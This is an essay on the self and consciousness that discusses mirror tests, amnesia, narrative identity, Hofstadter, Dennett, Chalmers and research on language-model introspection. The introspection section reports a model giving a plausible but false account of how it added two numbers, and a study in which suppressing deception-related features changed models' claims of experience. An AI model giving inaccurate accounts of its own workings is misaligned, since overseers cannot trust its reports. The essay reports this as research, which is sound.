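In 1970 the psychologist Gordon Gallup published an experiment on whether chimpanzees can recognise themselves. He gave four of them a mirror for ten days. At first they behaved as if they had met another ape, but after a few days they used the mirror to groom parts of their bodies they couldn't otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and put red dye, which they could neither smell nor feel, on one eyebrow and the opposite ear. When they woke, they seldom touched the marks until he brought back the mirror, and then they touched them repeatedly. Two chimpanzees that had never used a mirror didn't do this, and neither did monkeys that had used one.

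Beulah Amsterdam developed a similar test for children, using a spot of rouge on the nose. Her 1972 study included 88 infants aged three to twenty-four months. Recognition became common only towards the end of the second year, with about 65 per cent of those aged twenty to twenty-four months recognising themselves. Children begin to use their own names and words such as "me" at roughly the same age, which fits Hofstadter's picture of a self-symbol that grows slowly.

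But failing the test proves little. Tanya Broesch and colleagues gave a simplified version to 82 Kenyan children aged eighteen months to six years, and reported in 2011 that only two reached for the mark. The other eighty presumably had a concept of themselves, but perhaps they were unsure whether they were allowed to remove something an adult had put there. Dogs fail too, but they rely more on smell. In 2017 Alexandra Horowitz reported that dogs sniffed their own urine for longer when she had added another scent to it. But the dogs could have noticed that a familiar smell had changed without recognising it as their own.

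Passing the mirror test is also hard to interpret. Masanori Kohda and colleagues put a brown mark, which looks like a parasite, on the throats of cleaner wrasse, reef fish that eat parasites off other fish. By 2022, 17 of 18 fish had scraped their throats after seeing the mark in a mirror. They didn't scrape when they saw a marked fish of the same species, or when their own mark was blue or green. Either these fish have a concept of themselves, or an animal can pass by learning that the body in the mirror moves exactly as its own does. Hofstadter would probably choose the second explanation, since he says that perceiving a body part is not enough for a self.

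Daniel Povinelli and colleagues devised a test, published in 1996, that removes the clue of matching movement. While playing with a child, an experimenter secretly put a large sticker on the child's head, and a few minutes later showed the child a video of this. None of the two-year-olds reached up for the sticker, but a quarter of the three-year-olds and three-quarters of the four-year-olds did. One three-year-old called Jennifer named herself in the picture and mentioned the sticker, then asked why the girl was wearing her shirt. She could recognise her own face without connecting what had happened to the girl in the video with what was on her own head now.

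A child therefore seems to form a concept of her present body a year or two before she understands that she has a past that affects her now. This later understanding is much closer to what both Hofstadter and Dennett mean by a human self.

### People who cannot remember their lives

Nenu notes that on Hofstadter's account, memories of particular events contribute both to a person's "I" and to personal identity. A Canadian patient known as K.C. lost all such memories in a motorcycle accident in 1981, when he was thirty. He still knew many facts about his life, such as where he had gone to school, but couldn't recall experiencing any event. The accident also changed his personality, making him quieter. The psychologist Endel Tulving asked him to choose the words that described him from a list of traits. Tulving reported in 1993 that K.C.'s choices agreed with his mother's choices for him on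 roughly three-quarters of the words. K.C.'s choices matched his personality since the accident, even though he remembered no events from that period.

Stanley Klein and colleagues found something similar in D.B., a man of seventy-eight whose brain had gone without oxygen during a heart attack. He couldn't recall anything he had done or imagine what he might experience in the future. Yet his ratings of his own traits correlated at 0.64 with his daughter's ratings of him, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. For healthy people of his age and their children, the correlation was 0.57. He knew his daughter's traits much less well. His ratings of her correlated at only 0.23 with her ratings of herself, compared with 0.61 for the healthy parents. So he wasn't relying only on a general ability to describe people.

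Ticking adjectives is a limited test of self-knowledge, and the evidence comes from single patients. But these cases show that a person can know what he is like without remembering the events that made him so. Hofstadter's self-symbol could survive in such a person because it holds summaries such as "I'm not much good at this" as well as memories of individual basketball throws. A scale that gave D.B. a single score would have to combine his normal knowledge of his own character with his near-total inability to remember his past or imagine his future.

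Dennett can also account for the patients with amnesia in another way, because a person can be the central character of a story without remembering its events. K.C. knew the outline of his life, and his family knew far more. But he could no longer add memories of particular events to the story, so on Dennett's account other people had become its main authors.

### Strawson's case against narrative

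The British philosopher Galen Strawson remembers his past well but says he doesn't live his life as a story. In *Against Narrativity* (2004), he rejects two claims: that human beings typically experience their lives as some sort of narrative, and that they ought to, because a good life requires it. He thinks the second claim makes people who don't experience their lives this way feel that something is wrong with them.

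Strawson distinguishes Diachronic people from Episodic ones. A Diachronic person naturally thinks of her self as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. An Episodic person doesn't, although she knows she is the same human being throughout. Strawson calls himself Episodic. He can remember some childhood events from the inside, as he would have seen them then, but it seems clear to him that they didn't happen to the self he now experiences himself as being.

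People can think of themselves as lasting through time without telling a story about their lives, so Strawson names three further tendencies: looking for an overall form in one's life, telling it as a story, and revising it without noticing. He says he has none of these four tendencies, but concedes that his claim about revision is the weakest, since people don't notice when they revise their past.

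*The Self As A Universal Necessity*, an essay in defence of narrative, replies that Strawson's attempt to build a coherent case against narrative is itself a search for form. This objection fails because Strawson denies looking for form in his own life, and someone can write well-organised philosophy without caring about the shape of their life. The essay also objects that nobody need be wholly Diachronic or wholly Episodic. This is true, but Strawson's argument requires only that some people are largely Episodic.

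Marya Schechtman, an American philosopher whose book *The Constitution of Selves* (1996) Strawson criticises, has a better answer. In her 2007 reply, she says that to count as a person, someone must recognise that what they did earlier affects what they now owe and deserve, and that what they do now will matter to them later. She never required people to tell their life stories, even silently. An Episodic person who keeps up his pension and honours his old promises meets her requirement. For someone to have the same self over time, Schechtman also requires them to care about their past and future from the inside.

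Strawson had anticipated such a retreat. He wrote that if making a cup of coffee counts as narrative because one has to do things in the right order, then the claim that people live narratively is trivial. But meeting Schechtman's weaker requirement takes more than doing things in order. D.B. might have made coffee correctly, yet he couldn't have recalled a promise from the day before. The more serious difficulty is that recognising one's debts doesn't require a story, since a list of promises would be enough.

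Strawson also names Dennett as a target, and his report does count against Dennett's statement that all of us are virtuoso novelists. It counts less against Dennett's comparison of the self to a centre of gravity, because an anthropologist could predict what Strawson will do by treating him as one continuing character, as his readers do when they expect his next book to resemble his last. This would work however Strawson feels about his childhood.

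### What the robot car lacked

Infants and patients suggest that a simple self doesn't need stories or detailed memories. Machines raise the opposite question of whether concepts and stories would be enough for a self. Hofstadter took this up after Stanley, a robot car from Stanford, drove itself across the Nevada desert and an Intel executive announced that it could think. Hofstadter called this hype and compared Stanley's achievement to an ant following a scent trail across a vacant lot.

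Hofstadter then listed what the car lacked. It couldn't form new categories without limit. It had no memory of thousands of past experiences, no expectations, hopes or fears about its future, and no thoughts about what might have been. At one point Stanley overtook H1, a rival from Carnegie Mellon University. Hofstadter says a Stanley with an "I" would have wondered whether H1 was about to swerve and knock it into the ditch, as Stanley would have done in H1's place, and would have felt relieved afterwards. Turning the car's camera round to film the car would not have been enough to give it an "I".

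D.B. would fail most of this test, although he plainly had a self of some kind. The list therefore works better as a description of a normal adult self than as a set of requirements for having any self. It is still useful for comparing machines with people. Language models, neural networks that produce text one word or piece of a word at a time, now come much closer to meeting it than Stanley did.

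### Hofstadter on language models

In a 2022 article for The Economist, *Artificial neural networks today are not conscious, according to Douglas Hofstadter*, Hofstadter described questions that he and his colleague David Bender had put to OpenAI's GPT-3. When asked what fried eggs eat for breakfast, it answered toast and fruit. When asked when Egypt had been transported across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, it gave a date in October 2017. Hofstadter concluded that the model had no concepts and no idea that it was talking nonsense.

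The test was weaker than it looked, because GPT-3 could often distinguish sense from nonsense but continued in whatever manner the prompt suggested. In 2020 the researcher Nick Cammarata had already shown that it would answer "yo be real" to many absurd questions if the prompt included a few examples of that reply. But Hofstadter added that even a machine with flexible concepts wouldn't be conscious until it knew its own habits, strengths and weaknesses as well as people know theirs. He thought such a strange loop was at least decades away, though he asked readers not to hold him to it.

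A year later he had changed his mind about the distance. He told the interviewer Amy Jo Kim, in *Doug Hofstadter*, that with GPT-4 there seemed to be "something more there that merits the word I". He thought the models' words had begun to track the world reliably enough to have meaning. He reasoned that meaning implies ideas, ideas imply thinking, and thinking implies some degree of consciousness. He found the prospect terrifying and said he thought about it almost every day.

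The 2023 argument moves from meaning to consciousness without requiring that the machine know itself, which was the most important condition in 2022. Both versions have a basis in *I Am a Strange Loop*, where Hofstadter equates thinking, being conscious and having an "I". Language models make it necessary to check whether a system whose thinking is rich enough really does come to represent itself.

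Hofstadter has not become confident that the models have selves. The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023) reported that, within days of the interview's release, he published an essay in The Atlantic about a text in which GPT-4, writing as him, explained why he wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called the text a travesty and stressed that such systems had never had an experience outside text. In a 2025 letter, reprinted in Gary Marcus's *Are LLMs starting to become sentient?*, he told a reader that dozens of people had sent him passages in which chatbots talked excitedly about recursion and their own awakening. He found the passages glib, and wrote that being an "I" involves experiences in the physical world, with suffering, joy, curiosity and some fear of death.

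That standard is more demanding than either of the earlier ones, and it concerns what a creature has lived through as well as how it represents itself. Hofstadter still held his theory in June 2025, when he told Horgan (2025), in *Hofstadter on Strange Loops, Beauty, Free Will, AI, God, Utopia and Gaza*, that his 2007 book explains quite clearly what "I" and consciousness are. He also said that current AI still frightened him.

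Hofstadter was surprised that signals in the models travel only from the first layer of artificial neurons to the last, because he would not have expected deep thinking from a network without loops. Readers of *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, a forum post that reproduces part of the interview, pointed out that there is a loop, since the model adds each word it produces to its input before producing the next. One reader compared this to writing down one's thoughts and rereading them.

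Another reader objected that a single word carries very little of what the network has computed. Later steps can reuse much of the earlier computation, but in the standard design only the chosen word passes from the last layer back to the first. This loop is closer to Dennett's account than to Hofstadter's because it resembles his story of the ancestor who answered his own question.

### What the models know about themselves

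Of Hofstadter's conditions, current models come closest to meeting the one about categories. They can take a concept that a user has just invented, combine it with others and apply it to new cases. They also produce fluent text about themselves, although their designers didn't build in anything like a Gödelian loop. In *LLMs and self-referentiality*, a blog post of September 2026, the computer scientist Aaronson concludes that the idea that convincing conversational intelligence needs explicit self-reference should be discarded, as geocentrism was. He leaves open whether consciousness needs it. If he is right, Hofstadter can't infer a strange loop from intelligent conversation.

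Language models are weaker on memory. A model learns from an enormous amount of text, but most of it records other people's lives. It ordinarily remembers earlier conversations only if a developer stores notes and feeds them back to it, and then it is rather like K.C. reading a diary. A model can also resemble K.C. in being able to report a trait without recalling how it got it. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of risky economic choices that never described the choices as risky. When later asked to describe their attitude to risk, with none of the examples in view, the models chose words such as "bold".

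In *Looking Inward* (2024), Felix Binder and colleagues tested something like the ability to think about what one would do. They trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second letter. They then trained a different model to make the same predictions from records of the first one's behaviour. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8 per cent of the time. Llama apparently had information about itself that GPT-4o did not learn from the records of its behaviour. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks, and predicting a letter is very different from being relieved that H1 didn't swerve.

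Other results are less favourable. Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald (2025) studied 21 models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked each model which of two sentences was more grammatical and compared its answer with the probabilities it assigned to the sentences. A model's answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

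Researchers at the AI company Anthropic found an even closer parallel to Gazzaniga's patient with the shovel. In 2025 they traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the answer while another computed its last digit, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it gave the plausible but false explanation that it had added 6 and 9 and carried the 1, as children learn to do at school.

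A model's statements about itself therefore need checking against what happens inside it. Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025). He recorded the pattern of activity that a concept produces in a model, then added that pattern while the model was doing something else. He told the model that he might inject a thought and asked whether it noticed one. In one run he injected the pattern for text in capital letters, and the model reported a thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting. It reported this before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

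The most successful model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the best setting, and almost never claimed to notice a thought when there was none. That success rate is low, but guessing can't explain it. The experiment also provides direct evidence of a kind Hofstadter never had for human brains, because the experimenter changed an internal pattern and the model's report about itself changed to match. In his terms, this looks like a small part of "symbols for symbols". It doesn't show that the model has one large, lasting symbol for itself that governs what it does. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reported in November that work of this kind has continued.

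Statements about being conscious are harder to check. Scientific American reports that when Claude 4 was asked whether it was conscious, it replied that it was "genuinely uncertain", whereas most chatbots say no. Either answer could come from training. Cameron Berg and colleagues (2025) instructed several models to keep attending to their own processing, and most then described some kind of experience, which they rarely did after other prompts. In Llama 70B, such claims appeared in 96 per cent of runs when the experimenters suppressed internal features associated with deception and role-play, and in 16 per cent when they amplified them. This counts against the simplest version of Hofstadter's suspicion, that the model is just acting out science fiction. But the same features might affect how readily it repeats the denials its developers taught it, so the result doesn't show that the claims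 are true.

### Counterfeit people

A chatbot that talks about its feelings and its day closely resembles Gilbert, the character invented by Dennett's novel-writing machine, before Dennett gave the machine wheels and a camera. On Dennett's account, the chatbot could have a centre of narrative gravity, at least during a conversation, and a user might predict its answers well by treating it as a character. It has no biological self underlying the story, because it doesn't have to feed itself or protect its own parts from harm. Human selves began with that need, and Dennett's account is unclear about a narrative self without it.

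Dennett responded to chatbots in a 2023 Atlantic essay, published a year before he died. He called machines that pass for people "the most dangerous artifacts in human history" and wanted governments to outlaw making them, as quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*. *The Problem with Counterfeit People* (Wadler, 2023) reproduces his argument that democracy depends on the informed consent of the governed, and that whoever controls these systems could use people's fears and anxieties to capture their attention and wear down their resistance. Dennett proposed a compulsory watermark, modelled on the hidden pattern that protects banknotes, which phones and computers would detect and warn their users about.

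These passages don't argue that a machine could never be a self, which would have fitted badly with the rest of his work. A forged banknote can match a real one in every visible detail and still be worthless, because no bank backs it. A chatbot would be a counterfeit in the same way if it told as coherent a story as Ruth does and promised to phone on Tuesday, but then forgot the conversation and had nothing to lose by breaking its word.

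## Whether explaining the self explains experience

Neuroscientists might one day explain everything about Ruth's self-symbol, including why she tells Paul that the smell from the bakery was lovely. But nothing in their account would seem to explain why cinnamon smells like anything to her. The main objection to Hofstadter's and Dennett's theories of consciousness turns this worry into an argument:

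1. A complete account of how a system represents itself describes the system's structure and what its parts do.
2. Such an account leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be the system.
3. An account that leaves this open does not explain subjective character.
4. So a complete account of how a system represents itself does not explain subjective character.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and most of the dispute is about the second one. Nagel supported it in his essay on bats by observing that one could ascribe any set of functional or representational states to robots that behaved like people but experienced nothing. An analysis of the mind in terms of such states could therefore be true of something with no subjective experience. His deeper argument compared experience with lightning, which scientists came to understand by setting aside how it looks to human beings.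 A Martian who couldn't see could understand lightning just as well. But how an experience is for the person who has it is what scientists are trying to explain, so setting that aside would leave it unexplained.

Neither point shows that the gap is permanent. Someone who doesn't know what makes a creature conscious can wonder whether any robot she describes feels anything, but this may only reflect her ignorance. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) argued that more knowledge of the same kind would not help. He distinguished the psychological sense of a word like "pain", which refers to whatever state plays the causal role that functionalists describe, from the phenomenal sense, which refers to how pain feels. He treated self-consciousness as psychological, just as he had classed the self-concept among the easy problems, and suggested that self-consciousness might be access to a model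 of oneself.

Chalmers could therefore accept most of what Hofstadter says about the self-symbol. He complains that *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) deals more with introspection, free will and the sense of self than with experience. That seems fair, since Hofstadter said there only that self-monitoring resembles consciousness. The disagreement has not ended their friendship. Horgan reports that Chalmers presented an award to his former teacher in New York in June 2025.

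### Experiences that are already mine

The Danish philosopher Dan Zahavi raises a related difficulty for Dennett. In *Subjectivity and Selfhood* (2005) and later work, he accepts that people's stories about themselves help to shape who they are, but denies that a self could begin with a story. He holds that every experience is present to someone as her own before she reflects on it or describes it. If Ruth burns her hand, for example, she feels the pain as hers without having to work out whose it is. Zahavi calls this feature of experience the minimal self. He doesn't regard it as a separate thing that has the experiences, and he thinks infants have it too.

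A person may also know a true story about herself without realising that it is about her. The American philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn bag, until he realised that he was the shopper. He had known all along that somebody was making a mess, but only the thought "*I* am making a mess" led him to stop and deal with the bag in his own trolley. A narrator who tells a story about herself therefore needs some way of marking information as being about herself.

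But this mark doesn't have to be an experience. Dennett's robot could treat signals from its own camera and battery differently from other information, much as his lobster does with its own claws. Perry's example supports the part of Zahavi's argument about what a narrator must be able to do. The other part is about how experiences are present to the person who has them. If Zahavi is right about that, a story about Ruth's pain presupposes her subjective character and can't explain it.

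Hofstadter faces the same difficulty in his dialogue between Strange Loop 641, who defends his theory, and Strange Loop 642, who doubts it. Strange Loop 642 keeps asking which of the world's strange loops is *me*. Strange Loop 641 answers that an "I" is an outcome, not a starting point. Hofstadter writes that nobody was in the brain at first, and somebody gradually formed there, like condensation on a windowpane. This explains how a brain could come to ask the question, but Zahavi would reply that a newborn's pain is already painful *for* the newborn, long before anything has formed that could say "I".

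Some people with schizophrenia report that certain thoughts in their minds belong to someone else, which seems to contradict Zahavi's claim. He answers that these people find the thoughts disturbing because the thoughts occur in their own experience. This answer preserves his claim but weakens it, because "mine" now means little more than "present in this stream of experience". An experience that doesn't seem to belong to anyone would be a harder case for him.

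### Absorption and stillness

The British psychologist Susan Blackmore made a similar point against Hofstadter. In *What Am I?*, her review for Nature (Blackmore, 2007), she agreed that a strange loop makes sense of moments when people are aware of themselves or puzzle over what they are, but asked about the rest of the time. The theory seems to imply that people are mostly not conscious. She thought this might be true, but noted that Hofstadter doesn't discuss it. The self also seems to be absent in moments of complete stillness or absorption in a task. People describe these moments as clearer than ordinary consciousness, which would be odd if consciousness and the self were the same thing.

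Blackmore also objected to Hofstadter's claim that nobody can do without the illusion of the self, since some people have tried to let go of it and may have succeeded. Hofstadter calls that aim noble but doomed (Strange Loop 641). He argues that people couldn't survive if they stopped perceiving trees, dogs and other people, and that those who say they have let go of the illusion are fooling themselves. His argument doesn't settle the matter, because someone might stop representing herself for twenty minutes and still perceive trees.

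A 2006 brain-imaging study of absorption by Ilan Goldberg, Michal Harel and Rafael Malach gives Blackmore some support. Volunteers in a scanner sorted pictures slowly or quickly, or judged their own emotional responses to them. An area at the front of the brain was active when they judged their responses, but its activity fell below the resting level when they sorted quickly. The volunteers were plainly seeing the pictures during the fast task, so perception continued while activity associated with thinking about themselves declined.

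Researchers have also asked people about stronger forms of selflessness. In 2016, Matthew Nour and colleagues published a questionnaire of eight statements, such as "I lost all sense of ego", which 691 people completed online about their drug experiences. People who had taken higher doses of psychedelics tended to score higher, whereas cocaine was associated with an inflated sense of self. Also in 2016, Enzo Tagliazucchi and colleagues reported brain scans of 15 volunteers who had received LSD in one session and a placebo in another. Those who reported more loss of self on LSD also showed a larger increase in communication between certain brain areas and the rest of the brain.

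Alex Gamma and Thomas Metzinger (2021) analysed 1,403 questionnaires from meditators in 57 countries about experiences of "pure awareness". The answers to the 92 items fell into twelve groups, one of which concerned emptiness and awareness without an ego. Fynn-Mathis Trautwein and colleagues (2024) asked 46 long-term meditators to reduce their sense of being a self in a body, recorded their brains' magnetic fields, and interviewed them in detail. One kind of rhythmic activity decreased in an area towards the back of the brain, mainly among those who described the most radical changes, such as losing the sense of acting or of looking out from a particular place.

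These reports are good evidence that people can have vivid experiences without thinking about their life stories, and perhaps without a sense of owning a body, but weaker evidence that every kind of self-representation stops. Raphaël Millière and colleagues argued in 2018 that the sense of self has several parts, and that drugs and meditation can disrupt different ones. To report the experience, a person also has to remember it and describe it as hers, so her brain must have kept some connection between the experience and herself. Many meditators have been taught to expect the self to vanish, and people who take a strong psychedelic usually know they have taken one. The brain measurements show that real changes in the brain accompany the reports, but nobody knows how to measure a self-symbol.

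Hofstadter could accept that people remain conscious when they lose their sense of self in a task, because he holds that consciousness is thinking. A climber absorbed in a rock face has many active symbols, for holds, distances and the rope, even if her self-symbol is quiet. But then activity among symbols makes her conscious whether or not her "I" is involved, which conflicts with his claim that consciousness and the "I" are always present to the same degree. Deep stillness in meditation is harder for him to explain because hardly any symbols seem to be active. He would have to say that the meditator was less conscious than usual, although she remembers being more conscious.

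### Hofstadter's case that consciousness is thinking

Hofstadter expected readers to complain that he had explained the self and left out experience. To defend his view that the two are the same, he compares "self" and "consciousness" to two descriptions of prime numbers. Some primes, such as 5, 13 and 17, are one more than a multiple of four. Some primes are the sum of two squares. These sound like unrelated properties, but apart from 2, which is 1 + 1, exactly the same primes have both:

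5 = 1 + 4, 13 = 4 + 9, 17 = 1 + 16

Half of this is easy to prove. The square of an even number is a multiple of four, and the square of an odd number is one more than a multiple of four, so the sum of two squares leaves a remainder of 0, 1 or 2 when divided by four. An odd prime leaves 1 or 3, so an odd prime that is the sum of two squares must leave 1. The other half is harder, but Leonhard Euler proved it in the eighteenth century. The comparison shows that two descriptions can pick out the same things even when their wording doesn't suggest it. But mathematicians accept this case because they have a proof, and Hofstadter has no comparable proof about consciousness.

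Hofstadter writes that consciousness is "the dance of symbols inside the cranium", and he illustrates this with an example of thinking. A promising student called Nicole visits his research group, gets on well with everybody, and writes warmly afterwards. After two weeks of silence, she sends a stiff note saying that she has chosen another university. The episode reminds him of a job candidate who turned down a generous offer years before, and of a woman who seemed fond of him and then drew away. Hours of talk are eventually condensed into a single concept, "jilted". In this example, the brain perceives a pattern among its own symbols much as it perceives a magnolia tree.

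A sceptic will ask who perceives the activity of symbols in the brain. Hofstadter replies, much as Dennett did to believers in the Cartesian Theater, that a separate watcher would raise the same question again. In his view, the only perceiver is further activity among the symbols. But Nagel and Chalmers ask why this activity should feel like anything, and a person can ask that while agreeing that there is no separate watcher.

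In the dialogue, Strange Loop 642 says that seeing a purple flower involves a feeling that comes before any words or ideas, and that she loves its rich, velvety purple purely for itself. Strange Loop 641 asks why she calls it velvety. The word suggests to him that the colour has brought back memories of touching velvet, perhaps a cushion in childhood, so her experience depends more on other things than she thinks. He then asks whether middle C on its own attracts or repels her. It does neither, yet a melody made of such notes can move her deeply. He concludes that feeling comes from the pattern, not from a special property of its parts.

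The example of velvet shows that a seemingly simple sensation may depend a good deal on memory. The example of music shows less, because middle C still sounds like something even though it has no emotional meaning on its own, as Strange Loop 642 could have pointed out. Hofstadter has explained how notes that leave her indifferent can combine into music she loves, but not how parts without any experience can combine into something that hears a note.

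Strange Loop 641 argues more effectively against the idea that experience needs a special ingredient, which he names "feelium". He says that if scientists found such a substance in higher animals, people would just wonder how a lifeless substance could give rise to feeling. He also points out that his opponent is inconsistent, since she first says that a brain's complexity has nothing to do with whether it feels, and then says that a mosquito's brain is too simple to enjoy a purple flower as she does. But these arguments work only against someone who thinks an ingredient would explain experience, and the objection is that structure and function don't explain it either.

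### Zombies

Chalmers supports the second premise with the philosophical zombie, an imaginary physical duplicate of a conscious person that talks and behaves exactly as the person does but has no experience. He doesn't believe that zombies exist. He argues that the description contains no contradiction, so such a being is possible in principle and the physical facts alone don't guarantee experience. He contrasts this with water. Someone who knew everything about water's molecules could work out that it would flow and boil, and so couldn't coherently imagine the same molecules behaving in the same way without forming a liquid.

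This resembles Descartes' argument that he could exist without his body, and one can reply to both that our idea of the physical facts may be incomplete. Chalmers answers that we would learn only about more structure and functions from further physics. It is hard to know whether that is true of every possible discovery.

Hofstadter retells the story with two machines in two universes with identical physical laws. Both machines prove that a fixed chord of a circle subtends the same angle at a point as the point moves along an arc. Machine Q is ecstatic about its proof. Machine Z matches it down to the last quark and praises the proof in the same words, but feels nothing. A second Chalmers travels around Machine Z's universe lecturing on his unfortunate zombie twin, and he chuckles in the same places as the real one.

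One of Hofstadter's reasons for rejecting the story, which he takes from Dennett, is that people who claim to imagine zombies are really picturing glazed eyes and flat voices, although they have agreed that zombies would behave exactly as we do. For example, when Strange Loop 642 imagines a mere strange loop seeing a purple flower, she has it "drone" the word "purple" like a telephone menu. This is a useful warning that we can easily imagine something other than what we agreed to imagine. But a careful philosopher can imagine a being with a warm voice instead and still ask whether it feels anything.

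Hofstadter also invents a school of philosophers who believe that every pile of leaves contains an undetectable essence called Leafpilishness. He asks what determines which piles have it, whether it covers the dirt on the leaves, and what happens when two piles share a few leaves. He thinks anyone who adds consciousness to the physical facts faces the same absurd questions. They are fair questions for someone who believes that souls attach to certain bodies, but Chalmers holds that laws of nature connect experience with physical organisation, so that in our universe anything with a brain's organisation would have the corresponding experiences.

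In a 1995 paper, Chalmers supported this view by imagining that surgeons replace a man's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that do the same job. His behaviour never changes. If the final silicon brain had no experience, his experience must have either vanished with a single chip or faded along the way. If it faded, at some stage he would have seen only the faintest pink while sincerely saying that he saw bright red. Chalmers found both outcomes implausible, and concluded that the silicon brain would have the same experience as the original. He and Hofstadter therefore largely agree about which machines would be conscious, but they disagree about whether a machine's organisation *explains* its consciousness or a further law has to connect the two.

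Hofstadter's remaining objection concerns a zombie's beliefs. Chalmers's zombie twin is supposed to believe sincerely that it enjoys ice cream, but Hofstadter asks, "Isn't sincere belief a variety of feeling?" He lists verbs that run from "agonize" and "suffer" through "notice" and "believe" to "bounce" and "stop", and asks where in the list the verbs that apply to zombies begin. A defender of Chalmers can answer that "believe", like "pain", has a psychological sense, in which it means a state that guides speech and action, and that a zombie would have beliefs only in that sense.

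Dennett had already illustrated this answer in *Consciousness Explained* with the zimbo, an imagined zombie that keeps track of its own internal states and of its keeping track of them. A zimbo could notice that it was angry with Paul, wonder whether the anger was fair, and decide to apologise. It would also believe that it was conscious. It represents itself about as fully as a creature with a strange loop does, so it is what the second premise says is possible. Dennett thought that anyone who imagined a zimbo in detail would find that consciousness was not a further thing that could be removed. He later compared trying to remove it to trying to remove a person's health while leaving every organ working perfectly.

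Hofstadter similarly writes that consciousness "is not a power moonroof", an optional extra that a car buyer can leave out. He says it is more like the engine's power, which nobody can order separately. But an engineer can calculate an engine's power from its design, and a doctor who says that all of someone's organs work perfectly has already said that she is healthy. Nobody can work out from a zimbo's design that cinnamon smells of anything to it. Hofstadter and Dennett reject the second premise, but their comparisons only illustrate their view of consciousness and don't give a critic a reason to think the premise is false.

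However, Ruth's zombie twin would also phone Paul and tell him that the smell was lovely, for the same physical reasons as Ruth. If such a twin is possible, Ruth's experience of the smell doesn't seem to be needed to explain why she talks about it. Chalmers acknowledged that this is uncomfortable, and replied that Ruth knows about her experience because she has it, not because of any effect it has on her. Her twin would say the same with equal confidence. Some philosophers conclude that this confidence is all there is to explain. Hofstadter comes close to this when he accepts, as a fair description of his view, that all of us are unconscious but believe we are conscious. In his preface, he says that nobody can really prove anything in philosophy, and that a writer will probably convince only readers who already held a fairly similar position.

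### Swapped colours

In a related argument, everyone is conscious, but people's experiences might differ without anyone being able to tell. John Locke suggested in 1690 that a violet might look to one man as a marigold looks to another. Both men would learn the same colour words and sort flowers in the same way. If this is possible, a description of what people do with colours leaves out how the colours look.

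Hofstadter tries to make the idea ridiculous by extending it. He asks whether all fifty million French people might see blood as Americans see a blue sky, although their brains are wired in the same way, and whether freedom might feel to one person as imprisonment feels to another. He argues that nobody could hear the two ends of a piano keyboard swapped without noticing, because the lowest notes shade into vibrations that people can feel in their bones and the highest don't. He sees no reason to treat colours differently, since red and blue light also differ physically, even if people can't feel the difference as a vibration.

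Hofstadter's piano example shows that an experience's connections with other experiences limit what one could swap it for. Colours have such connections too. A dark enough yellow looks brown or olive, while a dark blue still looks blue, so exchanging yellow and blue would probably show up in what people say about shades. But Hofstadter insists that the two people's brains must be identical, which makes the objection easier to answer. His theory locates consciousness in the pattern of symbols, so a critic needs only two people whose symbols work alike and whose neurons differ.

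Some people may actually see red and green reversed. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in 1996 that two genetic conditions cause red-green colour blindness. In one, the eye cells that normally contain the pigment for long wavelengths contain the pigment for medium wavelengths. In the other, the reverse is true. A man with both conditions would have the two pigments exchanged. He could still tell tomatoes from grass, but the signals would reach his brain by swapped routes. One genetic model predicts about 14 such men in every 10,000. Nobody knows whether tomatoes would look to him as grass looks to others, because a growing brain might adapt to the signals it receives. But the question makes sense even if experience depends entirely on the brain.

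### A state that represents itself

In the spring of 2003, two young philosophers, Ken Williford and Uriah Kriegel, wrote to Hofstadter about a collection of essays they were preparing on the idea that consciousness involves self-reference, a position between his and his critics'. They quoted his complaint that he had shouted a cherished message into an empty chasm. He sent a chapter four times longer than they had asked for, and Williford helped him cut it in half. The chapter, "What is it like to be a strange loop?", appeared in 2006 at the end of *Self-Representational Approaches to Consciousness*, in a part called "Beyond Philosophy", though Hofstadter wrote that he couldn't see why it was beyond philosophy. He expanded the full-length version into *I Am a Strange Loop*.

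The idea goes back at least to the nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano, who held that someone who hears a tone is also aware, in the same act, of hearing it. Kriegel developed the idea in *Subjective Consciousness* (2009). Joseph Levine begins his review of the book with a distinction that he and Kriegel share. When Ruth sees a ripe tomato, her experience has a qualitative character, which is the reddish way the tomato looks to her. It also has a subjective character, which is the fact that the experience is like anything *for her* at all. This sense of "subjective character" is narrower than Nagel's. Seeing grass would differ in qualitative character but would also have subjective character. Kriegel thinks subjective character is the heart of the hard problem.

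His account is that a mental state has subjective character exactly when it represents itself in the right way. Levine sets out three conditions. The state must represent itself non-derivatively, which means that its meaning doesn't come from an interpreter, as the meaning of words on a page does. It must pick itself out specifically, not just fall under a description such as "all my current mental states". And it must represent itself essentially, as Perry did when he finally thought "I am making a mess", but not when he was thinking about the shopper with the torn bag.

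The first condition excludes the Gödel sentence, which refers to its own number only under a code that a logician chose. Kriegel's loop is also much smaller than Hofstadter's. A single experience of a tomato can represent itself even if the person has no life story and no large symbol for herself, so a theory like this could cover infants and animals. The theory also suggests an answer to Blackmore, because Kriegel distinguishes focal from peripheral awareness. While Levine typed his review, he attended to the words on the screen but was also dimly aware of the envelopes on his desk. Kriegel thinks people are peripherally aware of their own experiences in a similar way, even when they attend only to the world. An absorbed climber would have this awareness without thinking about herself.

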